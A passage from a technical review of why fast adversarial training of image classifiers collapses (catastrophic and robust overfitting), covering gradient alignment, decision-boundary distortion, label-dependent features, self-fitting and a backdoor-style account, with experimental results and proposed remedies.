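The same paper found that a smaller learning rate could help against a collapse but did not prevent one. Robust overfitting, by contrast, tends to begin after the learning rate has become small.

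### Cases that blur the line

Training with a multi-step attack does not rule out catastrophic overfitting. At ε = 8/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion reached 48.4% robust accuracy with two-step training, close to the 50.0% of PGD-10 training. At ε = 16/255, two-step training averaged only 9.9% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 14 points, while PGD-10 training averaged 33.2%. This wide spread suggests that some runs collapsed and others did not. Adding a penalty that kept the gradients aligned raised the two-step average to 29.8% and reduced the standard deviation to 0.4 points.

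Step size matters as well as the number of steps. *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (He, Li et al., 2023) varied both at ε = 16/255. With steps of 12/255 or more, extra steps did not prevent a collapse. This may be because each step still relies on a linear approximation across most of the budget, as FGSM does.

With the number of steps fixed, increasing the step size at first made the network more robust. Larger steps then led to robust overfitting, and still larger ones to a collapse. He et al. scored each run by its lowest robust accuracy in the second half of training, so a brief collapse would count as much as a permanent one.

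Single-step training can also lose robustness slowly, so preventing catastrophic overfitting does not prevent robust overfitting. Rice and colleagues found that random-start FGSM collapsed under their 200-epoch schedule with a step of 10/255 but not with a step of 7/255. With the smaller step, PGD error on test images still rose from a low of 53.7% to 59.8% at the end of training. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained with FGSM and their gradient penalty for more than 30 epochs, the network did not collapse even after 200 epochs, but it became slightly less robust on test images.

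### An account based on features that classes share

Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, propose that in both failures the network loses cross-class features, those that several classes share. Wheels, for example, help a network distinguish cars and trucks from frogs, but they also raise the score for "truck" when the image shows a car. Early in adversarial training, using cross-class features lowers the loss overall. Once the loss is small, the extra score for the wrong class makes it harder to lower further, so the network relies more on class-specific features. Wei and colleagues argue that this shift makes the network less robust on new images.

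To measure how much the classes share, they use the network's last layer, which computes each class's score by multiplying every feature by a weight and adding the results. For class i, they average these products over attacked test images of that class, which gives a list of numbers Aᵢ. Class attribution similarity, or CAS, is then

CAS = Σ max(cos(Aᵢ, Aⱼ), 0), summed over all i ≠ j

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so the sum has 90 terms and CAS can range from 0 to 90. The table shows robust test accuracy and then CAS for PGD training at three budgets.

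| ε | Epoch 10 | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 36.9%, CAS 16.7 | 47.8%, CAS 25.6 | 42.5%, CAS 9.0 |
| 12/255 | 29.8%, CAS 15.6 | 38.7%, CAS 18.9 | 34.1%, CAS 8.7 |
| 16/255 | 23.8%, CAS 14.4 | 31.3%, CAS 17.5 | 28.1%, CAS 8.4 |

In a single-step run, CAS fell to 2.1 after catastrophic overfitting, which is an average cosine of about 0.02 per pair of classes. The average for the best PGD network at ε = 8/255 was 0.28.

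These measurements show that CAS and robustness fall together, but not that one causes the other. CAS alone cannot determine robustness, because the last checkpoint has a much lower CAS than the network at epoch 10 but is more robust at all three budgets. For the collapsed network, the low CAS might also be a result of the failure, because CAS uses attacked images and the attack now changes nearly every prediction.

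Wei and colleagues also use the table to explain why robust overfitting weakens at budgets above 8/255. In their account, networks trained at larger budgets learn fewer cross-class features, so they have fewer to lose. The fall in robust accuracy shrinks from 5.3 points at 8/255 to 3.2 at 16/255, but it stays between 10% and 12% of the best accuracy at all three budgets, so there may be little weakening to explain in these runs.

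Their mathematical argument uses a linear classifier with three classes. Each class has one feature of its own, with weight w₁, and each pair of classes shares one feature, with weight w₂. If the features have mean μ and standard deviation σ, and λ sets the strength of a penalty on large weights, adversarial training gives

w₁ = (μ − 2ε)/λ and w₂ = (μ − 2ε − σ/√π)/λ

for ε below μ/2, with w₂ set to zero if the formula is negative. For μ = 1, σ = 0.5 and λ = 1, a budget of 0.2 gives w₁ = 0.60 and w₂ = 0.32. At a budget of 0.4, w₁ is 0.20 and w₂ is zero, so the network ignores the shared features. Wei and colleagues prove that a larger w₂, up to the value of w₁, would make the correct class more likely to outscore any given wrong class under attack.

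The result shows that minimising the adversarial loss can discard useful features. But this loss is an average over the whole distribution of images, with no separate training set, so the model cannot produce the gap between training and test images that defines robust overfitting. The attack in the model also always finds the worst perturbation, which rules out catastrophic overfitting.

The closest thing to an intervention is knowledge distillation, in which the network learns from a teacher network's class probabilities as well as the true labels. For an image of a car, the teacher can assign some probability to "truck". Wei and colleagues found little difference in CAS between the best and last checkpoints when they used distillation. They also cite earlier work in which distillation raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 41% to 48%. They did not test whether it prevents a single-step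 collapse.

*Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) offers a competing explanation, that robust overfitting comes from excessive memorisation of labels that assign all the probability to one class. Distillation fits this explanation too, because its softer labels would reduce that memorisation. *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2022) investigates whether the mix of low-loss and high-loss training images is responsible. It reports that robust overfitting is common at large budgets but not at small ones, where most training images have a low loss.

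### Which remedies act on which failure

Early stopping helps with both failures but works better against robust overfitting. In the CIFAR-10 run, the best checkpoint had only half a point more clean error than the final network. Stopping before a collapse can reduce clean accuracy far more, as it did in Wong and colleagues' zero-start run. That run stopped after about 8 of its usual 12 minutes, so it missed the last part of training, when the learning rate falls to zero.

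A shorter schedule can avoid both problems. Rice and colleagues trained with random-start FGSM for 50 epochs, raising the learning rate and then lowering it to zero. The final PGD error was 53.2%, about the same as the best checkpoint of their 200-epoch run. They had to tune the length carefully, because too few epochs left the network undertrained and too many brought back robust overfitting.

More varied training data can reduce robust overfitting, though the benefit depends on the source. Rice and colleagues tried cutout, which hides part of each image, and mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. Final PGD error was 48.8% with cutout and 49.1% with mixup, both worse than the 46.9% from early stopping alone. Adding 500,000 images labelled by an ordinary classifier worked better. The best checkpoint reached 40.2% error, but error kept fluctuating over a range of almost 10 points,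 so choosing the right checkpoint still mattered. There is less reason to expect extra data to prevent catastrophic overfitting, because there the network loses its robustness even on its training images.

Training with a stronger attack, PGD-10 with small steps, avoided catastrophic overfitting in these CIFAR-10 experiments, but robust overfitting still occurred.

The evidence for weight perturbation and weight averaging is less direct. Weight perturbation makes small harmful changes to the weights during training, so the network learns to perform well despite them. Wei and colleagues list it among the remedies for robust overfitting but do not test it. Weight averaging might also help by smoothing out late changes to the weights, but Rice and colleagues did not include it in their comparison. Pan uses it against catastrophic overfitting by resetting the weights to their running average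 after a collapse.

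## Explanations from geometry: the loss stops being locally linear

After a collapse, one gradient step no longer finds the perturbations that PGD finds. This can only happen if the gradient changes somewhere within the perturbation budget, so several groups have looked for an explanation in the shape of the loss around each image.

### Measuring how linear the loss is

FGSM finds the true maximum if the gradient is the same everywhere within the budget. Because FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, it also finds the maximum if just the signs stay the same. For example, if raising a pixel increases the loss everywhere in the budget, the worst perturbation raises that pixel by the full ε, however much the steepness varies. If the signs change within the budget, FGSM can miss the maximum.

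Andriushchenko and Flammarion measure local linearity by comparing the gradient at an image with the gradient at a random point nearby:

gradient alignment = E [ cos( ∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y) ) ]

The noise η is uniformly random between −ε and ε for each pixel value, and E averages over images and noise. A loss that is linear within the budget has an alignment of 1. Perpendicular gradients have a cosine of 0, and two unrelated directions in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image typically have a cosine between about −0.02 and 0.02.

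This cosine was about 0.85 before training began, and it fell from 0.95 to 0.05 when their FGSM run collapsed. The cosine between the FGSM and PGD perturbations dropped at the same time. A slow decline in alignment seems harmless, since it occurred in ImageNet runs that never collapsed.

Alignment can miss some curvature. Teymourian and colleagues show why with a related measure, the cosine between the gradient that determines the attack and the gradient at the attacked image. Let g be the original gradient, H the matrix of second derivatives, and αv a short step. The new gradient is roughly g + αHv, and

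1 − cosine ≈ (α²/2) · ‖(Hv)⊥‖² / ‖g‖²

where (Hv)⊥ is the part of Hv perpendicular to g. Curvature that turns the gradient lowers the cosine, but curvature that only makes it longer or shorter does not. The formula is also only an approximation for small steps, and a full FGSM step may be too large for it.

### A network with one bad filter

Andriushchenko and Flammarion looked for what destroys linearity in their small network, which had collapsed at ε = 10/255. The network has one convolutional layer with four 3×3 filters, followed by a fully connected layer. Each filter computes a weighted sum over every 3×3 patch of the image, and a ReLU replaces negative sums with zero. Only patches with positive sums, called active patches, contribute to the gradient.

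After the collapse at around epoch 6, one filter had become a variant of the Laplace filter, an edge detector that compares a pixel with its neighbours and strongly amplifies noise. This filter and its outgoing weights then grew much larger than the others. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion set the filter to zero, alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71, about its level before the collapse.

For a network with a single filter, the alignment has a simple form. Let uᵢ be the outgoing weight for patch i, A the set of active patches in the clean image, and B the set after adding noise. Then

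cosine = Σ uᵢ² over patches in both A and B / √( Σ uᵢ² over A × Σ uᵢ² over B )

Suppose there are 100 patches with equal weights. An ordinary filter might have 50 active patches before the noise and 50 after, with 48 in common, which gives a cosine of 0.96. The Laplace filter's output was negative on most clean patches, but noise made it positive on nearly half. If it had 4 active patches before the noise and 50 after, with 2 in common, the cosine would be 2/√(4 × 50), or about 0.14. The gradient at the clean image would then be a poor guide to the gradient elsewhere in the perturbation budget.

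The experiment shows that one filter can destroy local linearity, but it does not show that deep networks fail in the same way. Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not identify specific filters that caused the collapse in deep networks. Restoring alignment also does not prove that the remaining three filters make a robust classifier.

### Why FGSM works at the start of training

They also prove that a single-layer network starts with well-aligned gradients. The proof assumes independent Gaussian weights, zero biases and patches z with random pixel values between 0 and 1. As the numbers of filters and patches grow without limit, the alignment is at least

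max { 1 − √2 · ( E [ exp( −(w·z)² / (ε²‖w‖²) ) ] )^½ , ½ }

where w is a filter's weights. With many random filters, the interactions between different filters average out, and the alignment becomes the probability that an active patch stays active after the noise. The noise is as likely to raise the filter's output as to lower it, so this probability is at least one half, however large ε is. At small budgets it is much higher, because the output is usually too far from zero for the noise to change its sign. For 3×3 colour patches and ε = 8/255, the bound works out at about 0.72, while the limiting value itself is about 0.99.

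This explains why FGSM is a good training attack at first. An alignment of 0.08 is far below what random weights give, so training must have created the structure that defeats FGSM. The result does not predict whether or when this will happen.

### A boundary that bends around the training example

Kim, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, looked at the loss along the FGSM direction. After catastrophic overfitting, the network classified the full-size perturbation correctly but misclassified smaller perturbations in the same direction. They call this decision boundary distortion and attribute it to training only on perturbations of the maximum size.

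A one-dimensional example shows how training can favour such a shape. Let j be the perturbation in pixel levels, from −8 to 8. Let m be the network's margin, which is positive when the prediction is correct, and let the loss be log(1 + e⁻ᵐ). Two networks have the following margins:

- straight: m = 1 − 0.1j
- bent: m = 1 − j + j²/6

The table gives the loss for each. A loss above 0.69 means that the prediction is wrong.

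| Perturbation j | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Bent | 0.31 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.31 | 0.03 |

The loss rises with j at the clean image in both networks, so FGSM moves to j = 8. The loss there is 0.60 for the straight network and only 0.03 for the bent one. PGD-10, starting at j = 0 with steps of 2 levels, also ends at 8 on the straight network. On the bent network, it moves to 2, then to 4, where the slope has changed sign, and then alternates between 2 and 4. It ends at 4 with a loss of 0.87 and a wrong prediction. The true maximum is 0.97, at j = 3.

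The bent network therefore has the lower loss under FGSM training, while the straight one has the lower loss under PGD training. FGSM moves in the right direction here but goes too far, whereas in the cubic example from the background section it moved in the wrong direction. The straight network has a gradient alignment of 1. In the bent network, the slope keeps its sign for j below 3, which covers 11/16 of the budget, so the alignment (the average cosine) is 11/16 − 5/16, or about 0.38.

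To measure distortion in real networks, Kim and colleagues took the images that a network classified correctly both without an attack and after a full FGSM step. They tested 100 points along the step for each image. Distortion is the share of these images that the network misclassified at one or more of the points. The bent example counts as distorted because its prediction is wrong between about 16% and 59% of the full step.

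They tracked the measure through a 200-epoch run with random-start FGSM on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Distortion appeared in epoch 22, just as accuracy under 7-step PGD collapsed. It disappeared between epochs 45 and 72, when the network regained its robustness, and then returned for good as the network lost it again. Networks trained with two-step PGD or TRADES never showed distortion.

Other networks have the same kind of dip. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli found that a collapsed FGSM network was least accurate at about 20% of the full FGSM perturbation and became more accurate again beyond that. Teymourian and colleagues also stepped in the opposite direction, which should lower the loss. Their collapsed network remained accurate at 2/255 but failed at 6/255, so the loss surface bent on both sides of the image.

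### A collapse with a different boundary

Collapse can occur without distortion. When Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli trained a network with one step of DeepFool, the attack failed because its perturbations had shrunk. Unlike their FGSM network, this one developed no new decision boundary along the attack direction, and larger perturbations were still more effective than smaller ones.

The difference follows from how each attack sets its step size. With two classes, DeepFool estimates the distance to the decision boundary by dividing the margin by the sum of the absolute slopes, then moves slightly farther than that distance. If the margin is 1 and the sum is 0.125 per pixel level, the step is about 8 levels; if the sum rises to 0.5, the step shrinks to about 2. The attack can then fail if the margin flattens slightly before the predicted boundary, even if a somewhat larger perturbation would succeed.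 FGSM always takes the full step, so it can fail if the boundary bends around the endpoint of that step.

This account fits the measurements. After the collapse, gradients grew longer and the nearest boundary moved closer to the clean image in both networks, with larger changes in the FGSM network. The straight-line estimate had become unreliable in each case, so the loss of linearity is a more general explanation than boundary distortion.

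### Does lost linearity cause the collapse?

Because FGSM finds the worst-case perturbation when the loss is linear, every collapse must involve some departure from linearity. Low gradient alignment in a collapsed network is therefore weak evidence about the cause. Whether alignment fell before or after the collapse began is more informative.

| Experiment | Change | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Teymourian and colleagues | Gradient alignment begins to fall | About 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly diverge |
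| Pan | Cosine between the training attack and a PGD direction falls from 0.79 to 0.32 | Over the 200–300 batches before PGD accuracy falls |
| Kim and colleagues | The boundary becomes distorted | As PGD accuracy falls |
| Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli | DeepFool needs more steps to change the prediction | As PGD accuracy falls |
| Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli | Gradients lengthen sharply and a new boundary forms | After PGD accuracy reaches zero |

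The first two results suggest that the loss becomes less linear before robustness disappears. It is unclear how long before, because Pan smoothed the curves, which can make a sudden drop look gradual. In a run that Pan sampled every 100 batches, the cosine fell from 0.82 at the last robust checkpoint to 0.00 at the next.

Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's results also make boundary distortion an unlikely trigger of catastrophic overfitting. While PGD accuracy was falling, FGSM perturbations of every size they tested became less effective. Small perturbations became more effective than large ones only later. The FGSM direction apparently failed first, and the distortion along it developed afterwards. Once the attack is ineffective, training does little to discourage further curvature, so some of the distortion in a collapsed network may result from the collapse.

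A separate experiment is evidence against the idea that full-size perturbations cause catastrophic overfitting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion modified PGD-10 training so that every pixel moved by exactly +ε or −ε, as in FGSM. The networks did not collapse, and their robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD-10 training. Training only on full-size perturbations therefore does not cause collapse if the attack chooses their signs well.

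Varying the perturbation size is not enough to prevent a collapse either. The size has to suit the loss surface around each image. Kim and colleagues prevented collapse by choosing a size for each image, but when they gave every image in an epoch the average size from the same epoch of that run, the network still collapsed.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue that a random start helps because it makes perturbations shorter on average. Shorter perturbations make a linear approximation more accurate, since its error for a smooth function grows roughly with the square of the perturbation's ℓ₂ length. At ε = 8/255, the recommended random-start method gives perturbations about as long as those from FGSM with a step of 7/255. With early stopping, plain FGSM with this shorter step reached 45.4% robust accuracy, almost the same as the 45.6% with a random start.

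Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli tested this argument by stretching random-start perturbations to the full FGSM length. At ε = 8/255, training still did not collapse if the gradient step before stretching was at most 0.75ε, so length alone does not determine whether training collapses. A loss of local linearity could still explain the collapse, because the error of the linear approximation also depends on the perturbation's direction. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found much larger errors along FGSM perturbations than along random ones, and a smaller gradient step leaves the stretched perturbation closer to its random start.

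The most direct intervention is to penalise non-linearity during training. At ε = 8/255, FGSM training did not collapse when Andriushchenko and Flammarion penalised poor gradient alignment, changes in the gradient along the FGSM step, or gradient length. At 16/255, the first two penalties still worked, but results with the length penalty varied widely between runs. This suggests that keeping the gradient consistent matters more than keeping it small.

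Catastrophic overfitting can also be reduced without explicit gradient alignment. In *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that aligning the network's outputs instead of its gradients reduced it, as did adding noise to the images with no alignment term. Either change might still indirectly keep the loss close to linear.

Gradient alignment is also not enough for robustness. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion used the alignment penalty without FGSM training, robustness did not improve significantly. A linear classifier has perfectly aligned gradients but can still be easy to fool, as the logistic regression on MNIST showed. Linearity makes the one-step attack accurate, but the network must still learn to resist it.

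These interventions support the view that losing local linearity is a step towards collapse, but they do not explain why this happens during training. Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, argue that earlier work had not identified what makes the network so non-linear. They changed the training images instead of the attack or the loss. Adding a faint pattern that depended on the label caused FGSM training to collapse at budgets of 4/255 and 6/255, although training on the original images did not collapse at those budgets.

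## Explanations from features: what the network reads in the perturbation

With the pattern that Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues added, a training image x with label y became

x̃ = x + β · v(y)

Each class had its own pattern v(y) of coarse light and dark areas. Every value in the pattern was +1 or −1, so it changed every pixel value by exactly β. An 18-layer ResNet was trained on these images with FGSM for 30 epochs and tested on images with the same patterns.

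At budgets ε of 4/255 and 6/255, training collapsed when the pattern's strength β was close to ε. A much weaker pattern left the network about as robust as it was without one. With a much stronger pattern, the network classified images by the pattern alone and was highly robust, because the attacker could not erase the pattern. At 2/255, no pattern strength caused a collapse. At 8/255 most did, but training at that budget also collapses on the original images.

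The effect also appeared on four other datasets, in a wider network, and with random patterns instead of coarse ones. When perturbations were measured by their ℓ₂ length, the effect appeared at a budget of 1.5 but not at 1.

A linear classifier with two classes shows why the middle range is special. Suppose we add βu to every image in one class and subtract it from every image in the other, where u is a pattern of length 1 and β is its strength. Let γ be the largest contribution that an original image can make along u, in either direction. The score along u then favours the correct class by at least β − γ. The pattern is enough to classify every clean image if β > γ, but enough to resist ℓ₂ perturbations of length ε only if β ≥ ε + γ. With γ = 3 and ε = 6, a pattern of strength 8 identifies every clean image but is not robust by itself, so a robust classifier must also use the original image.

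Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested what real networks used by training them with β = 8/255 and ε = 6/255, then evaluating them on images with the right pattern, no pattern or another class's pattern. The network from ordinary training used only the pattern, so its accuracy was close to zero when the pattern was wrong. The PGD network used both the pattern and the image. The FGSM network did the same until about epoch 8, when catastrophic overfitting set in and it began to rely on the pattern alone.

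### Why the loss becomes curved

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measured the curvature of the loss by the largest eigenvalue of its matrix of second derivatives, averaged over 100 training images. Curvature rose steeply before epoch 8 under both FGSM and PGD training. It then levelled off under PGD but rose sharply under FGSM, to about 100 times the PGD value.

Since curvature rose under both PGD and FGSM training, a weak attack cannot be the whole reason. One proposed explanation is that the loss becomes more curved because the network has to combine the pattern with features of the image. PGD limits this curvature, but FGSM does not. Once the loss is curved enough for FGSM to fail, training no longer rewards robustness, and the network goes back to relying on the easier feature.

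A control experiment tested this by removing from each image everything that overlapped with the patterns before adding one. Training then did not collapse at any pattern strength or perturbation budget tested, and curvature stayed low. Even a pattern weaker than the budget was enough to classify every clean image correctly, so an easy but fragile feature is not enough to cause a collapse. However, the control also removed some coarse structure from the images, so it changed more than the interaction between the two kinds of feature.

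A second measurement supports their account. They fitted simple classifiers to the features in the network's next-to-last layer to see how much those features revealed about the original images. Under PGD training, the classifiers' accuracy rose along with curvature. Under FGSM training, their accuracy rose at first but declined after the collapse.

They also prove that robustness can require a non-linear classifier even when a linear one is accurate. In their construction, one coordinate separates the classes by a very thin margin. A robust classifier must also compute whether the number of 1s among k other coordinates is odd or even, which requires a polynomial of degree at least k. The proof does not show that natural images pose this kind of problem.

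The experiments with added patterns are causal evidence, because changing only the data made a stable training run collapse. The evidence from unmodified images is weaker. Curvature changes similarly on these images, and removing fine detail from CIFAR-10 raised the robust accuracy of FGSM training at 8/255 from 0.0% to 47.0%, but no amount of filtering prevented the collapse at 16/255. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues still consider features the most likely cause of catastrophic overfitting in general.

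Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues explain why the network loses local linearity, so their account doesn't compete with explanations based on that loss. It differs from label leaking because the label signal is in the clean image, not the perturbation. Before the collapse, FGSM perturbations partly lined up with the pattern of the image's class. Afterwards they resembled that pattern no more than a random vector would, and the researchers call them meaningless.

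The curvature can also make stronger attacks ineffective. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, 50-step PGD failed to find adversarial examples after the collapse, and only AutoAttack showed that the network was vulnerable.

### Testing whether the perturbation carries a label

He and colleagues dispute that the perturbations are meaningless. If they were, a collapsed network would in effect be training on clean images and should classify them well. But its clean accuracy can be low, especially at ε = 16/255.

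An FGSM perturbation depends on the image, the network's weights and the label used to compute it. He et al. call the part that comes from the image "data-information" and the part that comes from the network "self-information". The label belongs to self-information because it determines which weights in the last layer affect the gradient. In their account, the network learns to recognise its self-information, a process they call "self-fitting".

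The two kinds of information arrive mixed together, so He and colleagues kept the image fixed and changed the label. They gave each image a random label r and attacked it as if r were correct:

x_random = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, r))

They then counted how often the network predicted r. Without an attack, this should happen 10% of the time on CIFAR-10, and a working FGSM attack should lower that rate, because it perturbs the image away from the label it is given. After a collapse, the rate reached about 40% for a network trained at ε = 8/255 and over 90% at 16/255, where the label used in the attack nearly always determined the prediction, regardless of the image.

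The four-pixel classifier from the section on label leaking behaves the same way. At ε = 0.1, FGSM with label A raises its score by 0.4, and FGSM with label B lowers it by 0.4. The classifier therefore classifies any image with a clean score between −0.4 and 0.4 according to the label used in the attack. Doubling ε widens this range to −1.8 to 1.8, provided no pixel reaches the end of its scale. The larger budget strengthens the signal, which is also how He and colleagues explain the difference between 40% and 90%.

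Self-fitting is the closest of these accounts to label leaking. Kurakin and colleagues inferred that a network could recognise the one-step transformation, and the random-label test shows a network doing this. The result is also compatible with what Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found, since a perturbation can encode a label without resembling any feature of that class.

A network cannot pass this test if its loss is locally linear, because FGSM computed from label r then always raises the loss for r, making that prediction less likely. Self-fitting therefore requires the loss to be nonlinear within the perturbation budget. The loss can also be nonlinear without self-fitting, as in the cubic example from the background section, where FGSM fails even though there is no label to decode.

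He et al. argue that self-fitting causes the collapse, but its timing leaves room for doubt. The share of predictions that matched the random label rose gradually with further training, whereas robustness disappeared suddenly. The network may have lost its robustness first and then become better at reading the perturbations.

They also use self-fitting to explain why gradient alignment helps, since the gradient at a randomly perturbed image contains no signal from an FGSM attack. In their experiments, aligning the gradients at the clean and FGSM images did not prevent collapse. But Andriushchenko and Flammarion prevented it by penalising changes in the gradient along the FGSM step, so the result may depend on the exact penalty or training settings.

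### Channels that specialise

He and colleagues next looked for the part of the network that recognises the perturbation. The first layer of their 18-layer ResNet has 64 channels, each the output of one filter. They removed the channel whose output varied most across FGSM images.

| Network | FGSM accuracy, intact | FGSM accuracy, one channel removed |
|---|---|---|
| Not collapsed | 50.0% | 47.4% |
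| Collapsed | 99.3% | 13.0% |

Clean accuracy changed by only 0.4 percentage points in either network. In the collapsed network, the 13.0% accuracy is far below the clean accuracy of about 76%, so the perturbations still disrupted the rest of the network. The removed channel had been compensating for this disruption.

The division was less clear in a wider ResNet with only 16 channels in its first layer. Removing one of those channels lowered FGSM accuracy from 99.5% to 7.1%, but it also reduced clean accuracy by 10 points.

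This is causal evidence about how a collapsed network classifies FGSM images, but not about why it collapsed. Removing the channel left PGD accuracy near zero. When He and colleagues resumed training without it, the network soon regained robustness but later collapsed again.

Li, Wang and colleagues had seen similar recoveries. They trained a network with zero-start FGSM and switched to PGD for a few batches whenever it collapsed. The network recovered several times and was still robust at the end of training. A network that has just collapsed must therefore retain many of the features it needs for robustness, even if they later fade, as they did in the pattern experiments.

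Other evidence points to the early layers. *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2024) found that these layers became sensitive to small weight changes before later layers did, and that their largest singular values, which measure how strongly a layer can amplify its input, nearly tripled. Removing the largest 10% of weights from the first five layers of a collapsed network cut FGSM accuracy by 22 points but raised PGD accuracy to only 2.65%. This is weak support for the paper's claim that dependence on these weights triggers the collapse.

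In *Catastrophic Overfitting*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) object to choosing channels by their variance, because channels that respond to ordinary image content also vary a lot. They measured how much each channel's output changed between a clean image and its attacked version. After a collapse, a few channels changed far more than the rest, and the same channels did so across images.

Zhao and colleagues then altered these differences during training. At ε = 12/255, penalising them at one point in the network prevented a collapse, but the same penalty failed at four other points. At 8/255, where training had been stable, enlarging the differences in 10% of the channels caused a collapse. These interventions give stronger causal evidence than pruning a finished network, because they change whether the collapse happens. But the loss that induced the collapse also trained the network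 to classify attacked images without the selected channels, so the experiment partly created the division between channels that it was meant to test.

They do not claim that the two sets of channels are fully separate, since masking the selected channels also affected clean accuracy. They also found that adding random noise of up to 16/255 to the input raised a collapsed network's accuracy under 50-step PGD from 0.16% to 46.55%. Accuracy under AutoAttack was only 26.89%, and randomizing inputs is a known way to mask gradients, so the PGD figure probably overstates the improvement.

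### Collapse as a weak backdoor

A backdoor is a hidden response that an attacker plants in a network by adding a trigger, such as a small fixed pattern, to some of the training images. The network then assigns any image with the trigger to a chosen class but otherwise works normally. A related technique makes data "unlearnable" by adding faint patterns to all the training images without changing their labels. A network trained on such data learns the patterns and performs poorly on clean images.

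*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a collapse as a weak version of the unlearnable case, with FGSM supplying the patterns. The paper calls it weak because collapsed networks still classify most clean images correctly.

Zhao and colleagues first looked for separate pathways through the network for image content and attack signals. They compared the FGSM perturbations of different classes in a network trained at 16/255. The classes were clearly separated at epoch 5 but overlapped completely at epoch 20, after the collapse. They conclude that a separate adversarial pathway had come to dominate the gradient. The overlap shows that the perturbations had lost their class structure, but this could also happen in a network with a single pathway.

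The second test looked for a universal trigger for each class, shared by the perturbations of all its images. For class t, they kept a running average mₜ of the signed gradients s and updated it with each batch:

mₜ ← 0.9 mₜ + 0.1 · (average of s over the batch's images of class t)

They then added −α‖s − mₜ‖₂ to the training loss, which rewards perturbations that differ from their class average. Training on this term requires a differentiable approximation to the sign function. The table gives end-of-training results at 16/255. FGSM-MEP is a variant that starts each perturbation from those of earlier epochs and penalises changes in the network's output.

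| Training method | Trigger penalty | Clean | PGD-50 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-start FGSM | No | 80.80% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Random-start FGSM | Yes | 73.34% | 21.00% | 14.76% |
| FGSM-MEP | No | 88.07% | 3.74% | 0.08% |
| FGSM-MEP | Yes | 59.69% | 30.99% | 22.19% |

Zhao and colleagues take this as confirmation that the triggers exist. The penalty prevents a collapse, but it also makes the perturbations more varied, which could help even if the class averages never acted as triggers. Extracting the triggers and using them to cause a collapse would be a more direct test, but they leave that to future work. They also found that perturbations within a class were less alike under FGSM training than under PGD training, although the network's predictions on them were more alike. This is the opposite of what a strong shared trigger would suggest.

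A universal trigger is a special case of label leaking in which every image of a class receives the same perturbation, as with the linear classifier in that section. The random-label test is less demanding because it lets the network decode a different pattern for each image.

Neither self-fitting nor class triggers can account for every degenerate minimum, because the ImageNet networks reached one even though their training attack did not use true labels. The class-trigger explanation is compatible with the breakdown of local linearity. As with self-fitting, a trigger that FGSM computes from the true label can help the network only if the loss is locally nonlinear.

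### Repairs from backdoor defences

If a collapse resembles a backdoor, methods that remove backdoors might reverse it. Zhao and colleagues waited for the network to collapse, then fine-tuned it on clean images for one epoch. The table gives the final results for random-start FGSM at 16/255, with three runs per method.

| Repair | Clean | PGD-50 | AutoAttack | Stable runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.80% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0 |
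| Fine-tune all layers | 73.79% | 21.75% | 15.11% | 3 |
| Fine-tune only the early layers | 78.43% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0 |
| Reinitialise and freeze the early layers, fine-tune the rest | 72.82% | 21.87% | 15.22% | 3 |
| Reinitialise the early layers, fine-tune all | 72.82% | 21.98% | 15.28% | 3 |
| Same, with a limit on weight changes | 72.17% | 21.55% | 14.93% | 3 |

With FGSM-MEP, fine-tuning only the early layers worked in one of three runs, as did reinitialising and freezing those layers. The other three repairs worked in every run, but Zhao and colleagues warn that collapse tends to recur after fine-tuning.

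Training on clean images does not make a network robust, so the repair probably works by moving the weights to a point where FGSM is effective again. Fine-tuning all layers worked about as well as reinitialising the early ones, so these results do not show that the fault lies in a particular pathway.

For a more lasting remedy, Zhao and colleagues penalised unusually large weights, which they had observed in collapsed networks. If w̄ is the average absolute weight in a layer, each weight w in that layer adds

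exp( |w − w̄| / (w̄ + 10⁻⁵) − 10 ) · |w − w̄|

to the loss. The exponential leaves ordinary weights almost free. A weight of 3w̄ adds about 0.0007w̄, while a weight of 16w̄ adds about 2,200w̄.

All three runs were stable with either training method. Random-start FGSM reached a final accuracy of 15.70% under AutoAttack and 74.84% on clean images, while FGSM-MEP reached 22.21% and 65.33%. Simpler ways to limit the weights were less reliable. An ordinary penalty on squared weights did not prevent the late loss of robustness, and clipping large weights left training unstable.

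The same penalty also worked on some unlearnable data in ordinary training without attacks. The table gives accuracy on clean test images when the added patterns were specific to each class.

| Pattern strength | Ordinary training | With the weight penalty | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 17.50% | 86.71% | 86.95% |
| 6/255 | 10.05% | 86.48% | 86.89% |
| 8/255 | 9.85% | 46.57% | 86.32% |

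Zhao and colleagues say the first two rows support treating a collapse as a weak trigger effect. They attribute the failure at 8/255 to a network's ability to link a strong pattern directly to a label without developing unusually large weights. If so, outlier weights would indicate some kinds of trigger learning, but trigger learning would not require them.

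## Remedies that change the training attack

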